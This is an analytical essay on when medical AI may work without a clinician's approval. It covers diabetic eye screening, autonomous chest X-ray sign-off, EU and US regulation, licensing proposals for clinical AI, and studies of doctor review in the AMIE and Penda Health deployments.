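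| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by rebooking | Mostly, if someone stops the tablets in time | Only in part, because the disease progresses | Often not |
| Would anyone notice it? | The patient, within days | Perhaps a pharmacist | Probably nobody for months | Hard to tell from the cancer itself |
| Can anyone check the right answer? | Yes, against the diary | Largely, if the records are complete | Yes, with several radiologists | Seldom |
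| How narrow is the task? | Narrow, if it excludes symptoms | Narrow: same drug, same dose | One question, but about every disease in the image | Very broad |
| What happens without the service? | A telephone queue | The patient may run out of tablets | The report comes later | An oncologist decides |

A task whose errors are usually minor can still cause serious harm. Suppose a woman writes that she has had heartburn since last night, and the booking software offers her an appointment in nine days. If she is having a heart attack, the software has made a triage decision that nobody meant it to make. The hospital can still let the software book without a clinician's approval if it limits booking to appointments that a clinician or a standing rule has already called for, and sends any message that mentions a symptom to a nurse.

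Errors that nobody notices are easy to underrate. Suppose a hospital's booking software makes 10,000 appointments and gets 200 wrong. Nearly all of those patients will turn up at the wrong clinic or ring to complain, and the hospital will correct the mistake. Another program signs off 10,000 X-rays as normal and is wrong about 10. Its error rate is a twentieth of the booking software's, but those 10 patients have been told their X-rays are normal and won't come back until they feel worse.

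A hospital can measure an error rate only if someone can establish the right answer. Several radiologists can read the same X-ray and settle their disagreements, but if a patient dies a year after starting a new cancer treatment, nobody can tell whether another drug would have kept her alive for two. Showing that serious errors are rare also requires checking many cases. As a rule of thumb, if *n* checked cases contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (at 95 per cent confidence). To show that serious errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 prescription renewals, a hospital would need to check about 3,000 renewals and find no serious errors.

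This kind of testing is more feasible when the task is narrow. Software that can only repeat the same drug at the same dose can go wrong in fairly few ways. If it can also start drugs and change doses, testers have to cover many more combinations of drug, dose and illness. But even a narrow task can go wrong when the software's information is incomplete, as it did for the man whose spironolactone was recorded at another hospital.

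The case for letting software work without a clinician's approval is stronger where patients would otherwise get no care. A remote clinic with no eye specialist is choosing between software and no examination. Managers can abuse this argument, though, because a hospital can create the gap itself by leaving a post vacant. The fair comparison is with the best service the hospital could realistically provide, which may mean hiring someone.

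I would be wary of adding the six answers into a score, since a very narrow task may still produce errors that nobody notices. Cancer treatment does badly on nearly every question and should still require a clinician's approval. Prescription renewal is a reasonable candidate for running without approval if the drug has a wide safety margin, the software can read the patient's full records, and the pharmacy can recall the tablets. Errors in X-ray reading are hard to notice, so the software should sign off only the images it can classify most reliably.

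If a task fails the test, a clinician's approval won't necessarily make it safe. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. For some tasks, the hospital may do better without the AI.

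### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, does well on most of the six questions. The disease can lead to blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early, and experts can check a diagnosis against agreed grades. The need is also large, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

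IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Its trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. After four hours of training, ordinary clinic staff took four photographs of each patient's retinas. The software checked whether the photographs were good enough, then whether the patient had either more than mild retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina. Specialist photographers also took wider images and retinal scans, which an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded.

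For 819 participants, the researchers could compare the two answers:

| Reading centre's grade | AI detected disease | AI did not detect disease | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No or mild disease | 65 | 556 | 621 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the AI detected) was 87.2 per cent, and specificity (the share of people without it whom the AI cleared) was 90.7 per cent. Both estimates exceeded the targets agreed beforehand, which were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target.

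The AI missed mostly milder cases. It detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It was weaker at detecting swelling at the centre of the retina, finding 16 of the 19 cases that showed up on the retinal scan.

Follow-up care limits the harm from either kind of error. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye care provider, who examines the eye before anyone treats it. The 65 people with false alarms would therefore lose some time and perhaps money, but the AI's result alone wouldn't lead to unnecessary treatment. A patient with a negative result should have another examination a year later, which gives the clinic a second chance to find a missed case. But the second test may well repeat the mistake if a feature of the eye caused it.

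Patients whose photographs are too poor for a diagnosis also need a next step. The software gave no diagnosis for 33 people, even after staff had retaken photographs or dilated their pupils, and 10 of them had the disease. A clinic that recorded "insufficient quality" as "nothing found" would miss those 10 cases.

Whether the service saves anyone's sight depends on whether referred patients see an eye doctor. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. If half the group sees an eye doctor who detects 73 per cent of cases (the highest of three earlier estimates cited by Abràmoff and colleagues), about 37 patients get a diagnosis. If the AI screens all 1,000, it flags about 87 of the 100, along with about 84 healthy people. But if only half of those flagged go to the eye doctor, about 44 people with the disease get there, a much smaller gain than if everyone flagged went.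 A clinic that buys the software without helping patients get follow-up appointments may achieve very little.

According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, three such systems now have FDA clearance: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and Aeye-DS. Clinics have adopted them unevenly. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports a trial of an authorised system with a cheaper handheld camera, which could bring screening to clinics that can't afford the usual equipment. The camera captured a smaller area at lower contrast, so the developers adapted the AI and tested it again on 626 participants. A trial of an autonomous system validates the camera as well as the AI, so a clinic that changes the camera can no longer rely on the original results.

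### Signing off normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports and signs off adult chest X-rays without a radiologist reading them if it finds nothing abnormal, according to a vendor's listing, Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. It sends all other images to the radiologists' worklist with possible findings marked. According to another Sectra listing, *Oxipit*, the company launched ChestLink in April 2022, and the software has European certification as a Class IIb medical device.

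The vendor's listing credits ChestLink with "identifying normal chest X-ray studies with 99.9% sensitivity". In these studies, sensitivity refers to abnormal images, so the figure means that the software holds back 999 of every 1,000 abnormal images for a radiologist, not that it recognises nearly every normal one. In a Finnish study that Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* summarises, sensitivity was 99.8 per cent and specificity only 36.4 per cent, so the software also held back most normal images.

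The Finnish researchers analysed 9,579 past X-rays, of which a consensus reading classed 4,644 as normal. ChestLink would have signed off about 1,690 of the normal X-rays and about 10 of the 4,935 abnormal ones. So roughly 6 in every 1,000 sign-offs would have been wrong, and radiologists would still have had to read more than 80 per cent of the images. Oxipit reports that the software missed no critical findings, but this is the manufacturer's own account.

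AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes an independent Danish test of ChestLink on 1,529 patients. ChestLink could have removed up to 28 per cent of the normal X-rays from radiologists' work, and Louis Plesner, who led the study, said his team found no major mistakes. The result is encouraging, but the sample was small for detecting rare mistakes. Even if every patient's X-ray had been normal, ChestLink would have handled only 428 of them without a radiologist. By the rule of thumb above, finding no major mistakes in 428 cases is compatible with a true rate of 7 in 1,000.

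A hospital can make the software miss fewer abnormal images by lowering its threshold, the level of suspicion above which it sends an image to a radiologist. The software misses 20 of every 1,000 abnormal images at 98 per cent sensitivity, 10 at 99 per cent and one at 99.9 per cent. However, with a lower threshold it also clears fewer normal images on its own, so it saves less work.

Plesner and colleagues studied this choice in 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals, using a commercial tool outside its approved purpose. The Radiological Society of North America published some of the images that the tool or the radiologists misjudged. In a 67-year-old woman, the tool missed a tumour, which the original radiologist had reported, at the 98 per cent threshold but caught it at 99 per cent and above. In a 30-year-old woman, the radiologist had missed enlarged lymph nodes that the tool detected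 at every threshold. Overall, the tool could exclude disease with no more critical misses than radiologists, according to *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Analysis Shows Promise in Clinical Practice*.

Radiologists' errors also make the tests harder to interpret. In Finland, the original reports classed 4,451 X-rays as normal, 193 fewer than the consensus reading did. A study in Birmingham, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 clinical reports, far more than the other studies used. But another program had sorted those reports into normal and abnormal, and some of the reports may have been wrong. This kind of comparison measures agreement with clinicians, which is less useful than measuring accuracy.

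In Europe, the certificate allows hospitals to use ChestLink autonomously, which suits departments with many chest X-rays. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* recommends that each hospital first run the software on its own past images, then have staff monitor preliminary reports before allowing automatic sign-off. The tests in Finland and Birmingham used X-rays that clinicians had already reported, so they can't show what happens to patients when no radiologist opens the image, such as whether family doctors send a patient back when her cough persists after a "normal" result.

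### Why both devices answer only one question

Both devices perform a single task that feeds into an existing routine. The eye software separates patients who need an eye doctor now from those who can wait for the next screening. ChestLink identifies which X-rays need a radiologist. Neither device selects a treatment, and a human follows up on suspicious results from both.

This makes the AI's work much easier to test. The researchers could list every permitted answer, establish the right one for each patient and count the errors. They also knew the next step, so they could work out what each error would lead to. If the eye software could also prescribe injections into the eye, the trial's 65 false positives would be much more worrying, because they could lead to unnecessary injections as well as unnecessary appointments.

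But a patient may think the test covered more than it did. Eleven people in the eye trial had an enlarged optic cup, the hollow at the centre of the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma. The AI did not flag six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six would have some form of glaucoma. The software wasn't meant to detect glaucoma, so it hadn't failed at its task. Still, a patient who hears "your eye test was fine" may cancel the appointment at which an optometrist would have found the glaucoma. The clinic should tell her that the test checked only for diabetic eye disease.

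ChestLink's task is harder because "no abnormal findings" rules out tumours, infections, fractures, misplaced tubes and everything else an X-ray can show. A single rare condition that the developers overlooked can make a sign-off wrong. That is a good reason to set a high threshold for sign-off, even if radiologists then still do most of the work.

### European law and its new dates

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act does not require a clinician to approve every output of a medical AI.

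Paragraph 4 of *Article 14* requires the system to enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output. Because these duties concern what overseers are able to do, they leave room for software that signs off X-rays on its own, provided that somebody monitors it and can intervene. A radiology department could argue that it complies if it checked a sample of sign-offs every week and could switch the software off, but not if it could see only the total number of sign-offs.

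Awareness of automation bias is the weakest part. A developer can warn a radiologist that she tends to trust the machine, but she may keep trusting it, particularly when she has 80 images left to read.

These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that these products include medical devices.

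Device makers had hoped for an exemption from the AI Act, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that under the political agreement of May 2026, AI-enabled devices must meet the Act as well as the existing device rules. The deadline has been delayed, and two sources agree on the new date but not the old one. FEDIL's *AI Act Update* gives the old deadline for such products as 2 August 2027, while MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* gives 2 August 2026, which was the Act's general date for high-risk duties.

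If a hospital buys a system before August 2028, the duties may not apply to that system from that date. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, and the Omnibus clarified who benefits from it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The safest course is to write the Article 14 abilities into the purchase contract now.

### The American line between a device and advice

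In the United States, the FDA regulates medical software as a device unless it meets four criteria in federal law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency reads them. It is not binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to pursue. To escape device regulation, software must:

- not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart tracing;
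- work with medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines;
- support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing her judgement;
- let her review the basis of the recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by stating the software's purpose and inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested it, and showing what information is missing for the particular patient. Software for urgent, critical decisions can't meet it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that uses blood pressure, smoking and similar information to predict long-term risk of heart problems for a clinician to consider, but it does intend to enforce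 them if the program predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, which leaves developers with little guidance on cases between those two.

The results can look odd next to the six questions. Software that reads chest X-rays is always a device, because it analyses images. But the FDA gives a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist, with the supporting studies attached, as an example of software outside device regulation. Although the program deals with the most dangerous of the four tasks, it is outside device regulation because the oncologist can check the basis for its ranking and make the decision herself.

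This relies heavily on a review that may not happen. The FDA asks whether the software is intended to allow an independent review, and it assumes the professional has enough time and training. It doesn't check how many studies the oncologist opens. The doctor with one minute per renewal could approve every renewal even with perfect documentation on her screen.

Removing the approval step can also change a product's legal status, even if its code stays the same. Renewal software that gives a doctor its recommendation and the reasons for it might meet all four criteria for the exemption. If the same software sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, it no longer qualifies, because no professional receives a recommendation. The Utah acne app would have a further problem qualifying because it scores a scan of the patient's face, and the FDA counts images taken for dermatology as medical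 images.

The FDA says that software that directly advises patients meets the definition of a device, and it refers developers to its older policies. Covington criticises the FDA's guidance for not addressing such tools. Developers can learn from the guidance that a symptom checker for patients falls outside the exemption, but not what evidence the agency would want for one.

### Who may prescribe

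FDA clearance does not exempt software from the laws that reserve prescribing to licensed professionals. Software that renews prescriptions would need a clinician's signature or a waiver like the one Utah gave its pilot programs, even after 3,000 test cases without a serious error.

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) report in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off. They think independent practice "may still be a stretch", but also doubt that device regulation suits the newer systems. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks.

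By the six questions, renewing a stable patient's blood-pressure prescription is in some ways a better candidate for running without a clinician's approval than signing off an X-ray, because a pharmacist may notice an error and someone can stop the tablets. Yet the law requires a licensed person to prescribe, however low the risk of the particular prescription, while Europe has certified software that reports on X-rays without a clinician.

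### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bressman and colleagues propose licensing AI through a system modelled on the training and supervision of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A model would first pass technical tests of defined abilities, then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as a junior doctor does. Its licence would specify which tasks it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow and could withdraw permission. A board would repeat the tests every year, investigate complaints, and suspend or revoke licences.

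Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel make a similar proposal for AI that acts without a clinician's review. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes how it might work at a rural health centre that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialist exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe alone. It would have to hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope, and it would need a new licence every year or two.

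Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because the number of clinicians still limits how many patients can be treated. In Bergman's view, only AI that handles some care with little or no supervision would add capacity. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Emanuel also thinks human review may become harmful as the models improve. This could happen if, for example, an AI gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects 8 of those errors but wrongly overrules it in 15 other cases, raising the total to 27. Whether patients are worse off depends on the type of error, since preventing eight deaths would justify 15 unnecessary blood tests.

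One objection is that examinations test the wrong thing. A doctor who passes has also spent years with patients, so her score reflects abilities that the examination didn't test, while an AI's score may reflect much less. The proposal addresses this with the supervised period, and Bergman adds that hospitals must test each system on their own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for predicting dangerous infections, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not carry over. I think this is a fair reply, but it makes the supervised period far more important than the examination. Even if 500 reviewed cases contain no serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be 6 in 1,000.

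Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from AFT, an American union that represents health workers, reject the idea of AI as a provider. Michael Massey, a family medicine resident, recalls a patient whose dementia had progressed further than anyone had recognised. During a visit, Massey realised that the man had missed several appointments, and arranged closer follow-up. An AI might miss such a case, because a patient with dementia may give cheerful answers to its questions. It would then fail to hand the case over to a clinician, as supporters of licensing would say it must.

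The union also fears that licensed AI would give hospitals another reason not to hire staff, especially in rural areas, and Massey expects fewer young doctors to choose primary care. Bergman's argument about capacity doesn't resolve this concern, because licensed AI could worsen the shortage he wants to relieve. A regulator could limit the risk by granting licences for underserved areas only while the hospital keeps recruiting, though it would be hard to tell whether the hospital was really trying to hire.

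Massey also doubts that anyone would be accountable for an AI's mistakes. Under the plan by Bressman and colleagues, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted or higher-risk uses, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy. That would at least give the developer a reason to be careful. But liability works only if patients can find out what happened, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, warns that they may struggle to obtain the records they need. The group also objects to the term "AI doctor" because it suggests that the software has a physician's licence, judgement and duties to the patient. An official licence could strengthen that impression.

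ALEC's draft *Clinical AI Services Act* would require a licence for every fully autonomous clinical service. ALEC, a group of conservative state legislators, had not adopted the draft when it published the text. For AI that works under supervision or only gives advice, the requirement would depend on how serious or urgent the patient's condition is. New services would start with a provisional licence and restricted operation. These provisions fit the six questions fairly well.

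Other parts of the draft favour the companies. A rule that materially restricted what licensed AI may do would need six votes on a nine-member board, so four members could block it. Only four seats are reserved for practising clinicians. The state would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. Once the AI has its licence, the burden of proof would therefore fall on the regulator, which may depend on the company for the data.

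The draft also describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". A state can license a service but can't remove the FDA's authority over a product that meets the federal definition of a device. Bergman and Bressman both want a federal standard, partly to avoid such conflicts. Bergman would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. The office's certificates would bind the states, but states would keep control over matters such as supervision and scope of practice.

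Software updates would be hard to fit into any of these schemes. Critics writing in STAT News (2026) argue that the FDA's approval process suits static products better than systems that keep improving. IDx-DR was static because its developers locked the software before the trial. An update can change a system in many clinics at once, whereas a licensed doctor changes slowly. An annual test would come too late for a model that its developer replaces every two months. The licence would have to apply to a particular version, with new tests before an update reaches patients.

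## Placing the clinician's review before, during or after the AI acts

A hospital that wants a clinician involved in a task must decide when to involve her. She can check the AI's work after it talks with the patient, watch the conversation as it happens, or see the patient herself while the software checks her work. Researchers have tried all three arrangements, the first with actors and the other two with real patients. The timing determines how much of her time the service takes and which mistakes she can stop.

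### The AI asks, and a doctor answers later

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an AI that questions patients by text chat and works out what may be wrong with them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a version, g-AMIE, that withholds its conclusions from the patient until a doctor approves them.

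Suppose a woman writes that she has had a burning pain under her ribs for two weeks. The software asks about the pain, her past illnesses, medicines and family history. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions to tell them apart, such as whether the pain gets worse after fatty food. It then summarises her answers, lets her correct the summary, and tells her that a physician will receive the transcript. Throughout, it is not allowed to give her individual medical advice, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis for her particular case or a recommendation of tests, treatment or changes in lifestyle.

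Patients ask for advice anyway, and a chatbot trained to be helpful may give it. g-AMIE therefore has a second AI agent, the guardrail, which reads every reply before the patient sees it and makes up to three attempts to rewrite any that contain advice. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said it couldn't provide a diagnosis.

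After the chat, a third agent writes a medical note in a standard format, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees the transcript, the note and the message on one screen. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The review is asynchronous, so she can do it hours after the patient has logged off.

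Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scripted cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two control groups. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Under the same rule as g-AMIE, the clinicians took a history by text, gave no advice, and wrote a note and a draft message. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

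| Share of cases, per cent | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview gave no individual advice | 90.0 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (judged by an AI) | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably after review | 68.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |

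Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60 per cent of the time that physicians needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different doctors and cases, and most doctors talk to patients faster than they type. It also leaves out follow-up consultations, which the g-AMIE reviewers requested in one case out of 15. If a full consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12, follow-ups at that rate raise the average to over 13 minutes per patient and reduce the time saved from 40 per cent to about a third.

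### Errors that survived the doctor's review

Review by doctors did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. By the panel's ratings, the doctors' edits made the diagnosis better in 4 of the 60 g-AMIE cases and worse in 13. Edits helped more often when a human had done the interview, improving 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the other clinicians'. The panel thought the doctor had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 26 of the g-AMIE cases, and it rated 12 g-AMIE cases poor or worse overall after the review.

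The doctors were better at correcting invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A doctor can catch this kind of error by comparing the note with the transcript. An omission in the patient interview is harder to repair. g-AMIE covered only 64 per cent of the warning signs listed for each case (the clinicians covered 40 and 52 per cent), and a reviewer who notices a missing question can't ask it without arranging another consultation. Reviewers interviewed afterwards complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient or escalate the case.

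Some of the harmful edits may reflect disagreement between physicians. A good draft is also easier to make worse, and nobody had trained the reviewers for the job. Still, a hospital can't assume that a doctor's approval makes the AI's diagnosis more accurate. The next section covers other evidence that reviewers miss errors.

### Why the rule may handicap the human clinicians

The rule partly explains the wide gap between g-AMIE and the physicians. Medical students learn to form a diagnosis while they take the history, and practising physicians are used to telling patients what they think as they go. In the study, they had to hold back those opinions. One physician told a pregnant woman with epilepsy to have a blood test so that he could adjust her medicine. Nobody would have objected to this in an ordinary clinic, but it broke the rule because the reviewing doctor had not yet agreed.

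The clinicians had no training in the rule or in interviewing by text, whereas engineers had built g-AMIE for this task and tuned its guardrail on labelled conversations. The clinicians also had to type everything, including the note, so they kept their notes short, while length was hardly a constraint for the software. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. They suggest that the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians because they were more familiar with this kind of interview or had more years of practice.

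The study is decent evidence that software can interview patients under a strict rule and prepare a case for a doctor. But none of the doctors who interviewed patients were working normally, so it is poor evidence that patients would get better care this way than from a doctor working as usual.

### A physician watching every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports how a later version of AMIE was tested with real patients at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. This time, AMIE was allowed to tell patients what might be wrong. A physician watched each conversation live, because checking the transcript afterwards would have been too late to stop a frightening or dangerous remark.

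The patients already had an urgent care appointment. Up to five days before it, each patient chatted with AMIE on a computer while a supervising specialist in internal medicine watched the shared screen over a video call, with camera and microphone off. AMIE took a history and named possible diagnoses to discuss with the treating doctor. After the chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient to answer questions and correct mistakes. The treating doctor, who was never the supervisor, received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

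The supervisor had to stop the conversation if any of the following occurred:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else;
- significant distress caused by the conversation with the AI;
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement;
- a request from the patient to stop.

This never happened in 100 completed conversations, though supervisors stepped in with remarks three times. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future.

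By the rule of thumb in the previous section, no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of 3 in 100. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, so that rate could have meant about 44 stops if every patient had used AMIE. The real number might be higher, since the study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Screening missed two patients whose appointments listed another reason, and they had to leave the study mid-conversation because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem.

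Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the conversation and remained better after they saw the doctor. Most rated AMIE well for politeness, listening and explaining, but fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Some of the 20 patients interviewed said that it had helped them organise their thoughts, and that they felt less intimidated than they often did in a clinic.

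The treating doctors returned 60 questionnaires, including 16 for visits where the doctor had not had a chance to read AMIE's material beforehand. In the other 44, doctors described the material as helpful in 75 per cent of cases, trusted the information in 64 per cent, and said it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57 per cent. In one case, the doctor described it as somewhat harmful. Doctors said in interviews that they could spend the visit checking the patient's story instead of collecting it, though some complained that the transcript made them prepare for the same patient twice.

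### What a study without a control group can show

The Boston study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without AMIE. It can still show that the arrangement works in a busy clinic, that most patients who start a conversation finish it (100 of 114 did), and that serious problems are not very common. It is sensible to check these things before running a large trial, which would be reckless if one conversation in five needed stopping.

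However, the study can't show that AMIE improved anyone's care. The doctors who found the summary helpful might have said the same about a one-page intake questionnaire. The improvement in patients' attitudes is hard to interpret because they answered the second survey after a physician had spent time with them and corrected the AI's mistakes, so they may have been rating the physician as well. They also knew that someone was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system, and they received $25 (later $50) for taking part.

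AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases, and its first choice was right in 55. Physicians who rated the diagnoses and plans without knowing their source found no significant difference between AMIE and the treating doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they judged the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE no longer had the large lead over physicians that it had in the simulation. But the doctors could examine their patients, open the medical record and often read AMIE's transcript, so the study doesn't show how the two would compare with the same information.

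*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a more recent experiment, does have a control group. It randomly assigned patients using the Google Health app to one of two structured visit-preparation agents or to a chatbot with minimal instructions. Because every group used AI, the study can show whether the structure helps patients prepare, but not whether they do better with AI than without it.

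### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, reverses the order by having an AI review the clinician's decisions. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a one-year internship. These officers often have no senior colleague to ask, since sub-Saharan Africa has only about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

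*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult. Each time the officer finishes an important field in the electronic record, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with instructions based on local guidelines. The answer takes under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red warning, for example about missing vital signs, appears in a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

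WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert appeared about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

The alert has to come early enough to be useful. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. The check now runs while the officer is still writing.

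Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. For a sample of 5,666 visits, independent physicians rated the notes without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows results from March onwards, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

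| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | about 28% | about 19% | 32% |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 13% |

These are useful improvements for a tool that cost 4 cents per patient in the later trial, according to WEMU. But roughly half of the visits still contained a treatment error, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as one. The raters also saw only the notes, so if an alert prompts an officer to write down a question she would have asked anyway, her score improves without any change in the patient's care. This could explain part of the large reduction in history-taking errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the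 physicians who rated the notes.

### Getting clinicians to heed the alerts

Officers had to click on a pop-up when a red warning appeared, but early in the rollout 35 to 40 per cent of their visits still ended with a red warning unresolved. The share was about the same among officers whose warnings the software recorded without showing them.

Penda then worked hard to change the officers' habits. Managers and respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached individual officers. Penda told each officer how often she left a red warning unresolved and how she ranked among her peers, which surprised many of them. It also asked officers to write their notes during the visit, because some had been finishing them after the patient had collected the medicine. The share of visits left in red fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others.

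The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13 per cent afterwards. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls this active deployment crucial. That is plausible, but Penda also fixed slow response times during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software. Any benefit from coaching also didn't last for everyone, since the officers who ignored the most warnings improved at first and then slipped back.

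Some officers learned from the alerts. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45 to 35 per cent, so they were avoiding some mistakes before the software pointed them out.

Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that the median visit lasted 16.43 minutes with the AI tool and 13.01 without it. Sofi also reports that two patients who died during the study might have survived if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. In one case, the clinician ignored several red warnings.

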